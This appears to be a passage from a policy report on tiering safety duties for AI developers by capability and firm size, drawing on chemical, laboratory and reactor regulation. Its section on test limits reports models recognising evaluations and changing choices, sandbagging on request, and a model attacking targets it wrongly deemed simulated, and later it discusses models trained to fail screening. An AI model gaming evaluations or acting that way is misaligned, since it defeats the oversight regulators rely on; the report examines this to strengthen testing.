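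The AI Security Institute (AISI) is also working with developers on shared best practice, which could later feed into formal technical standards. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that AISI isn't trying to impose requirements. Small firms could use the recommended practices even if large companies do most of the drafting, provided the practices don't require a large company's staff.

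EU support mostly helps small firms understand the law. According to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), the AI Act gives them priority in regulatory sandboxes, training on the Act, and dedicated channels for questions. The Commission also runs a service desk and an online compliance checker. None of this helps a firm find out whether its model can attack a hospital, and the AI Office's help with evaluation is optional.

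*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes more direct help. It suggests that government safety institutes should set risk thresholds and document how to test for them, and that the AI Office's new network of evaluators could develop methods specifically for open-weight models. Small firms would then not each have to invent their own tests.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The paper proposes three levels of access, from asking the model questions to inspecting its internal workings with full information about it. A developer that plans to publish its weights could grant the deepest model access fairly easily, since it has less to keep secret. This firm would probably find it harder to pay an evaluator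 and to find one with time to spare.

### What the tests can miss

Even a well-funded evaluation can't prove that a model is safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. An accounting firm can be fairly sure it has found all its laptops, but a developer has no comparable way to know that it has found everything its model can do.

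Suppose the 15-person firm believes there is a 10% chance that its model has a particular dangerous skill. If the model has it, the tests will reveal it 70% of the time, and they never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the remaining chance is:

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 3.2%

The tests have cut the estimated risk substantially, by about two-thirds, but 3.2% is still high for a skill that could endanger many people. If the tests would reveal the skill only 40% of the time, a clean result would leave a 6.3% chance that the model has it.

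A test might miss something because the model recognises it as a test. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes its recent testing of frontier models before release. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model chooses to behave. In the technical report behind that account, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they expected.

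The 96% figure doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in 96% of cases. Anthropic's audit comes closer to measuring that. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) quotes the audit's main result: in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, a judge found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much.

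Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and that awareness of being tested may be more common than it believes.

This matters more for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A model may behave better when it detects signs of a test, but detecting them can't help it build an attack it otherwise couldn't build. It would have to underperform deliberately to spoil a test of ability. According to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, AISI found that models can sometimes do this when told to, but as of December 2025 it had no evidence of models doing so spontaneously. That finding is now a year old, and newer models recognise tests more often.

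For the 15-person firm, a high score is therefore much more informative than a low one. A working attack shows that the model can build one, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. If the model fails, the firm should give it better tools, more time and some training on similar tasks, then test it again before accepting the result.

Bad behaviour during a test also counts, even if the model thinks nothing is real. In the July incident at AISI, Mythos 5 often reasoned, without valid justification, that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation and found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies and recommend treating such behaviour as important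 evidence of a failure.

### Acting on the results

Awareness alone may change little, because other people would bear most of the harm. The 15-person firm could discover that its model is very good at attacking hospitals and publish it anyway, and the test scores might even attract customers.

At some large developers, test results are only weakly tied to decisions. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI has no procedure connecting a crossed risk threshold to a decision about release, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding". It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. A small firm short of money would be under at least as much pressure to release.

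Making firms aware of risks without requiring them to act could even discourage testing. A bad result might embarrass a firm or help someone sue it, while a firm that never tested could truthfully say it knew of no danger. A rule that required firms to disclose test results but not to test would discourage testing further.

The firm therefore needs to decide before the tests what it will do about each result. For example, it could commit to keeping the weights private if its version scores clearly higher on attack-building tests than any model people can already download. It also needs a rule for unclear results. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger protections when tests had neither definitively shown nor ruled out that the model had reached the company's danger threshold for weapons knowledge, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A rule like that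 suits tests known to miss things, though it would be expensive for a small firm if almost every result were unclear.

Garrone's defenders could reply that nobody can act on a danger they haven't found. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, supports this. It argues that dangerous-capability evaluations should count most in deciding which models get the tightest controls. Without a test result, a regulator would have to rely on cruder measures, such as compute or firm size.

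The reply is right about any duty that depends on how dangerous the model is, such as a ban on publishing its weights. But it is wrong about basic security, incident reporting and naming a responsible person, because the 15-person firm could do all of those on its first day, before running any tests.

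## How could duties be tiered, and who would fall where?

A warehouse with nine employees can hold enough poison to endanger a town. Lawmakers faced this problem long before AI, and the rules for chemical sites, biological laboratories and research reactors base the level of duty mainly on the hazard. A small operator may get a simpler way to comply, but having few staff doesn't put it in a lower tier.

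AI laws could follow the same pattern, but people still disagree about what to measure in an AI developer, whereas a chemical inspector can check how many tonnes are in a tank.

### Chemical sites

The EU's rules on major chemical accidents take their nickname from Seveso, an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976. *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), the current version, assigns each site to a tier by how many tonnes of dangerous substances it holds. For the most acutely toxic category, the lower tier starts at 5 tonnes and the upper tier at 20.

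An operator can't stay outside the rules by keeping a little of everything, because the European Union requires it to add up the fractions. Suppose a site has 3 tonnes from the most toxic category and 25 tonnes from a less toxic one, whose lower threshold is 50 tonnes:

3/5 + 25/50 = 1.1

The total is at least 1, so the site belongs to the lower tier.

Operators in both tiers must notify the authorities, take all necessary measures against major accidents and write a prevention policy. An upper-tier operator must also send the authorities a safety report showing that the operator has identified the possible accidents and drawn up emergency plans. For a new site, the authorities must give their conclusions on the report before the operator starts building or operating.

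Neither staff numbers nor revenue affects the tier, so a ten-person firm with 30 tonnes of the most toxic substances still has to produce a full safety report. Small operators get some allowance in how they carry out the policy, because their safety management has to be proportionate to the hazards and to the complexity of the organisation. Lower-tier sites may also use simpler arrangements.

Tonnage seems to be a fairly good guide on average. *Seveso Lower Tier Establishments* (Wood, 2011) examined the major accidents that fifteen EU countries reported from 1999 to 2008. Upper-tier sites had about five times as many accidents as lower-tier sites, although there were roughly as many sites in each tier. But accidents at lower-tier sites killed almost as many people (30 versus 34) and injured far more (553 versus 72).

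One explosion at a fireworks store in the Dutch city of Enschede in 2000 caused 22 of those deaths and 540 of the injuries. The EU revised its criteria for explosives in 2003, and Wood writes that the site would probably be in the upper tier under the new criteria. An AI threshold could also put a dangerous developer in too low a tier, and lawmakers might find out only after a disaster.

National authorities estimated for Wood that, on average, about two-thirds of lower-tier sites belonged to small or medium-sized enterprises and a quarter had fewer than ten employees. Asked which sites were typically a problem, 10 of 21 authorities named small and medium-sized firms. One described companies where the owner is responsible for everything and knows little about the rules. Another thought the actual risk could be greater at lower-tier sites because upper-tier sites manage their risks better.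 A small operator may therefore need more attention than a large one with the same hazard.

Some sites below both thresholds could also cause a disaster. *Regulatory Proposals for Non-seveso Establishments* (2025) suggests legal duties for them, with the most emphasis on making managers aware of the hazard and how it could affect local residents. This resembles Garrone's awareness-first approach, except that managers must learn about the danger to their neighbours as well as to their own firm.

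### Laboratories and reactors

Biological laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels. According to St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups*, level 1 suits well-understood organisms that don't consistently cause disease in healthy adults. The levels correlate with how dangerous the organism is, but the planned work also matters. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, an advisory American manual, makes assessing that work its core principle.

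WHO (2021) uses COVID-19 to show how safety controls can vary with the activity. People can do rapid tests outside a laboratory, while growing the virus requires much stricter controls. WHO expects this flexibility to help laboratories make better use of limited resources. An AI law could likewise treat the same model differently depending on whether its developer runs it behind filters or publishes the weights.

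Small institutions also get some relief from having to set up their own review committees. American institutions that do certain kinds of genetic research need a biosafety committee to approve it, and NIH's *FAQs on Externally Administered IBCs* allows them to use a committee run by someone else. That committee must have the right expertise, know the local laboratory conditions, and include at least two outside members who represent the surrounding community. Someone at the institution must have the authority to carry out the committee's decisions. The research still needs the same approval.

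Research reactors offer the closest parallel to compute thresholds. Adams explains in *The Application of a Graded Approach* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sorts them mainly by thermal power (the heat they produce), which ranges from 5 watts to 20 megawatts. At reactors of 2 megawatts or more, inspectors normally complete their whole programme every year and spend two weeks on site. For smaller reactors, the programme takes two years, with one week on site each year.

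One operator can have reactors in different categories. Texas A&M University has a 5-watt reactor and a 1-megawatt reactor, and the larger is in a higher category for emergency planning.

The 2-megawatt line has a physical basis, because around that level air alone may no longer keep the fuel cool enough if all the coolant escapes. Reactors above 10 megawatts count as "test reactors" and get stricter treatment, as do reactors above 1 megawatt with certain riskier features, such as liquid fuel. But Adams found no clear explanation in the historical record for the 10-megawatt line.

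Lawmakers could copy that last idea for AI by setting a lower compute threshold for models with unusually dangerous training data. Pistillo and colleagues warn that specialised biology models may pose significant risks with little compute, and a single threshold for all models would miss these.

Nuclear regulators call this a graded approach. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Use of a graded approach in the application of the safety requirements* (2023) defines it as applying safety requirements in line with the risks, "without compromising safety". In the United States, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to impose on research reactors only the minimum regulation that still protects the public. This relief depends on what the reactor is for rather than on the size of the university or other organisation that runs it.

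### What should the line for AI measure?

Laws and proposals for AI have used at least five tests, and each has a good argument behind it.

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and so take precautions, such as better cybersecurity, while the model is still being built. Pistillo and colleagues add that outsiders can check the figure afterwards, because cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour. A frontier developer also can't cut its compute much without making its model worse. Capability tests have none of these advantages until there is a model to test. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, since models like Kimi K2.5 can nearly match others that used many times more compute.

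SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only if that computation cost more than $100 million. As chips get cheaper, developers with smaller budgets can reach a fixed compute threshold. Adding a cost threshold keeps them out of scope without anyone having to update the law.

A model's cost is hard to work out. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, give the example of a model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on about a million worked answers. They estimate that the final training run probably cost less than $1,000. Producing the answers very likely cost millions, and including all of Meta's and DeepSeek's related research would bring the total closer to $1 billion. The highest figure is about a million times the lowest, so whether the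 law covered the model would depend on its accounting rules.

Appenzeller and Perault, who both work for the investor a16z, prefer to tier duties by revenue, partly because it shows who can afford to comply. Revenue is also easier to establish than the cost of a model built on several earlier ones. They also think governments should regulate how people use AI, not how it is developed, and a revenue test fits that view because it applies only once a developer has customers.

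They don't settle on a figure. They consider the $5 million in a Colorado proposal far too low, mention a Texas proposal of $100 billion, and suggest that lawmakers might borrow the $550 billion cutoff from a bill on competition in online markets. If applied to revenue, the $550 billion cutoff would exempt every specialised AI laboratory in the world.

A revenue test is a sensible way to identify which developers can pay, but it doesn't measure danger. It takes effect too late if a developer publishes weights before it has any sales, or if a model causes harm during testing, as OpenAI's research model did.

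A fourth option is to assess the whole company, because its security and its willingness to delay a release affect all its models, including those it never releases. A company also knows its own total spending, even if it can't tell how much someone else spent on the model it started from. New York's original bill partly took this approach. In the conversation that a16z published, Perault describes thresholds of about $5 million for a single model and $100 million for a company's total training costs. New York dropped the total-cost test in 2026 when it adopted California's wording. A test of total spending alone would miss a small company with one cheap but dangerous model.

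The remaining option is to measure capability directly. Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, wants Congress to have CAISI develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities, consult companies about it and update it regularly. Equally capable models would then face the same rules however their developers made them, and a large but harmless model would avoid the strictest ones.

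Maldonado also points out that no model on the market had crossed 10²⁶ operations when the Biden administration chose that threshold in 2023, and says Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. Like the 10-megawatt line for reactors, the threshold has no strong technical basis.

Maldonado is right that capability is closest to what these laws are meant to control. But a developer can't know its tier until it has trained and tested the model, and tests can miss capabilities. Maldonado also leaves the hard part, choosing the tests and the scores that matter, to CAISI. So capability works best alongside a measure that is easier to apply, to decide when developers should test, and a financial measure, to decide who pays.

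### A rule with two axes

The rule below is an original proposal that combines parts of existing laws. A model's capability would determine what its developer has to show, and the developer's size would determine in what form and by when it has to show it, and how much public help it gets.

A developer would first have to find out whether its model needs attention. It would run a short set of screening tests before selling or publishing a model, or using it widely inside the company, if any of these conditions applied:

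- Training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.
- The developer spent more than $100,000 on fine-tuning a model that had already gone beyond the lowest group in the table below, or on training with such a model's outputs.
- The regulator asked for the tests because of the model's public results.

The government would supply the tests for free and keep some of them secret, so that developers couldn't train for them. The tests would cover the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice. For each risk, the regulator would set a danger level, such as the ability to complete a realistic attack on a simulated company network. Unlike the EU's standard for high-impact capabilities, this level wouldn't rise as the best models improve.

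| Screening result | What the developer must show |
|---|---|
| Low: below the danger level for every risk | The results, with new tests after each material change |
| Elevated: above the danger level for at least one risk, but no more dangerous than a model anyone can download | A full evaluation of that risk, working safeguards, protected weights before release, and incident reports |
| High: above the danger level and more dangerous than any downloadable model for at least one risk | All of the above, plus an outside evaluation that the regulator sees before release |

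Size would matter only after this. Companies with fewer than 250 staff, the EU's limit for a medium-sized enterprise, could use a short template instead of a long safety framework. They could put one named person in charge instead of a board committee, and would get six extra months to write general policies. They would still have to test before release and report incidents as quickly as larger companies.

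The government would pay most of the cost of an outside evaluation for developers whose total yearly spending, including computing, is below €50 million. A developer's staff and spending totals would include those of any company that controls it.

The exact numbers are placeholders, but the template would need more care, because vague wording in the Seveso rules caused years of trouble. About ten years after the earlier directive took effect, Wood found that national authorities still disagreed about what a lower-tier site's prevention policy should contain. Typical policies ranged from one page to more than 200. A short form would give a small AI developer little relief if its expected length were unclear.

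### Four developers

The rules can classify the same company differently, as four hypothetical examples show. All four companies make their models available in both California and the EU.

The fine-tuner has 12 people and little revenue. It has spent $500,000 on further training of an open model close to the frontier.

The funded laboratory has 40 people, $2 billion from investors and no revenue. It has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. (At Arcee's price, this run would cost about $4.6 billion, so the laboratory would have to pay less than half as much per operation. That seems possible, since Arcee's budget also covered salaries and three other models.)

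The distiller has 300 people and $150 million in revenue. It used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model on the outputs of a much stronger one.

The giant has 100,000 people and $200 billion in revenue, and its model took 10²⁷ FLOP.

The table uses NIS2 only for its size test, because the directive has no category for AI developers. The last two rows assume that screening finds at least one dangerous capability in every model.

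| | Fine-tuner | Funded laboratory | Distiller | Giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2's size test | Below the cap | Below the cap | Above the cap | Above the cap |
| California SB 53 | Probably outside | Lower tier | Outside | Upper tier |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Normally outside | Full assessment, some lighter paperwork | Outside, unless the Commission designates the model | Full assessment |
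| Two-axis rule: what to show | Elevated or high | Probably high | Elevated or high | Probably high |
| Two-axis rule: form and cost | Short form, public help | Short form, pays for itself | Full form, pays for itself | Full form, pays for itself and helps fund others |

NIS2's size test does worst, because it would exempt the funded laboratory but cover the distiller, whose model took less than a thirtieth as much compute. SB 53 would require only the giant to have a framework for testing dangerous capabilities. The EU AI Act does much better. It would require a full assessment from the giant and the funded laboratory, but normally not from the other two.

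The distiller is only 20% below the EU's threshold. New York's original bill might have covered its model, because that version included distilled models and the training would have cost about $120 million at Arcee's price. The current New York law doesn't cover the model, and neither does California's.

The two-axis rule would put all four through screening. The fine-tuner might face stricter duties than the distiller if its extra training made the model better at hacking than any model people could already download. That would look unfair to anyone who compared the two companies' finances, but it follows from judging them by their models.

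The rule is also less predictable. The funded laboratory knows from its training plan that the AI Act will apply, but the fine-tuner might not learn which group it falls into until after it had spent the $500,000. It could reduce that risk by testing the open model before training and again partway through.

### Is the funded laboratory really small?

The company probably counts as a small enterprise under the EU's general definition. It has fewer than 50 staff, and it passes the financial test because it has no turnover, even though it has raised $2 billion. It could therefore use the Code of Practice's lighter rules on oversight and reporting.

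The laboratory's ownership could change its classification. If a cloud company with 150,000 employees bought 30% of it, the laboratory would have to add 45,000 people to its headcount and would be too large to count even as a small mid-cap. A 24% stake would add no one to the headcount, and neither would a 30% stake held by a venture capital company.

If the cloud company held a majority, all of its staff would count toward the laboratory's headcount. Ten venture capital funds could together own all of the laboratory without adding to that headcount, provided none of them controlled the laboratory.

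The model would be the same in every case. Under the AI Act, the difference between 24% and 25% affects only paperwork, because the laboratory has to do the full assessment either way. Under a law that exempted small enterprises altogether, it could determine whether anyone had to test a model trained with three times California's threshold compute.

The distiller has too many staff to be an SME. But its turnover is below €150 million as long as a euro is worth more than a dollar, so it is a small mid-cap unless counting its owners' figures puts it over the limits. As a small mid-cap, it could claim most of the same relief if the Commission designated its model.

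### Fixed costs

One objection to requiring the same tests of small firms is that they can't afford them. Suppose a full evaluation costs €1 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a firm with €10 million in sales, but 0.2% for one with €500 million. The larger firm could undercut the smaller one because it can spread the cost over more customers. Appenzeller and Perault warn that rules like this would leave fewer firms in control of the market.

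The calculation is a good argument for helping small firms pay. If the government covered 80% of the evaluation's cost, the smaller firm would pay €200,000, or 2% of its revenue. The government would have to cover 98% to bring the firm's payment down to 0.2% of revenue.

Covering 80% of costs for 50 small developers would take €40 million a year, which five large developers could fund with fees of €8 million each. American nuclear regulation already charges some reactors far more than others, though for a different reason. In 2015, according to Adams, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission charged $5,030,000 for a power reactor and $83,500 for a research reactor, about a sixtieth as much.

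Revenue is a misleading measure of the burden for some firms. The funded laboratory has no revenue, but €1 million is less than 0.1% of the money it has raised. This is the main reason to base public help on spending.

Help would not remove the whole burden. Participants at the 2009 seminar that Wood describes said lower-tier duties could remain disproportionately heavy for small businesses, and authorities often struggled to find ways to lighten them. Staff time is probably harder to subsidise than an outside test. A 12-person firm has to explain its model to the evaluators, and the people who can do that are also building the product.

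### Splitting a company or a model

Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. a16z makes this point in its case against compute and cost tests, and suggests that developers might outsource some of their training.

The giant might move its riskiest training into a new company with 12 employees and no sales. SB 53 already addresses this by counting the revenue of affiliates. Under the two-axis rule, the giant would gain very little even if the regulator missed the connection, because the model would face the same tests and the giant would save only some paperwork and the cost of an evaluation.

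A developer can also split the model. Pistillo and colleagues describe a worry that companies could train several models below a compute threshold and combine their outputs. The Seveso method of adding fractions would help. Two models that work together and each took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train would add up to 1.2 times California's threshold. The regulator would also have to test the models together, in the form that customers use.

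Seveso also requires authorities to identify separately owned neighbouring sites where an accident at one could make an accident at another more likely or more serious, and the operators must exchange information. An AI law could similarly require the developer of an open model to share its test results with companies that build on it. A company fine-tuning the model could then concentrate on what its own training had changed.

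A developer could cheat on capability tests by training a model to do badly on dangerous tasks whenever it detected that it was being screened. Keeping the tests secret and having evaluators train the model further would make this harder, and heavy penalties could discourage it, but a regulator might not be able to tell deliberate failure from real inability. Compute thresholds don't have this weakness. For models above 10²⁵ FLOP, the regulator should therefore examine a low screening result more closely before accepting it.

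### Can regulators keep up?

A rule that requires more testing also requires people to check the tests. The IAEA (2021) presents a graded approach as a way for nuclear regulators to make the best use of their "generally limited resources". Under the two-axis rule, regulators would spend less time on large but harmless models and more on small developers that current laws do not cover.

Evaluating the high group would take roughly 35 full-time staff if 100 models a year reached it and four evaluators spent four weeks on each, a total of 1,600 person-weeks. That is a small number for a government agency, but AI companies compete for the same specialists. Screening would involve many more models, perhaps thousands of fine-tuned versions, so it would have to be mostly automatic. The $100,000 minimum would exclude hobbyists and most university projects.

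The rule would also exclude someone who spends $50 removing an open model's refusals. No tiered system is likely to stop them, because they wouldn't register anyway. The rule is meant for companies that would follow it but might otherwise cause harm through carelessness.

The regulation of chemical sites in the EU suggests that even an established system falls behind on its checks. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), the system covered 11,059 sites in 2022. Over the previous four years, authorities had inspected an average of 65% of upper-tier sites at least annually, with the rest on schedules based on an appraisal of their hazards. They had inspected 86% of lower-tier sites at least every three years. By 2022, 21% of the emergency plans for areas around upper-tier sites had gone untested for more than three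 years. Countries mostly blamed the pandemic, but some also cited shortages of staff and money.

These authorities can at least intervene when they find a serious problem. Nine countries reported banning a total of 67 sites from operating during that period. An AI regulator could order a company to switch off a service, but it couldn't do the same for weights that people had already downloaded. If it had too few evaluators, it should probably start with models whose developers plan to publish the weights.

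A long queue for review would hurt small firms most because they have less money to live on while they wait. The regulator could set itself a deadline, after which the developer could go ahead, but an overworked regulator would then let some dangerous models through unchecked. For the high group, it would be safer to pay approved outside evaluators to do the reviews, much as American research institutions can use another organisation's biosafety committee.

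### Developers abroad

In a16z's view, strict rules would slow American companies while people kept downloading powerful models from China. "Bad guys don't tend to follow rules," Appenzeller says. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that data centres could move to countries with weaker laws, because developers can rent computing power remotely.

A government has some power over a foreign company that wants customers in its market. The EU AI Act applies to providers that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based, and a regulator can fine them or restrict sales. The regulator has much less power over a laboratory that has no European office and posts its model weights online for free.

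The two-axis rule would reach some of these models indirectly. If the 12-person fine-tuner started from a Chinese open model, it would have to screen its own version before selling it. The regulator could also test the original model, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and warn hospitals or software companies about its capabilities. Criminals could still download the original in either case.

Foreign releases would also change domestic duties. A model is in the high group only if it is more dangerous than anything people can download, so each stronger open model from abroad would move some domestic models down to the elevated group. That makes sense for a single decision, because publishing a second model with the same abilities adds less harm than publishing the first. But one careless laboratory abroad could then loosen the rules for everyone else. The elevated group therefore keeps the full evaluation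 and the duty to have working safeguards, and loses only the outside evaluation that the regulator would see before release.
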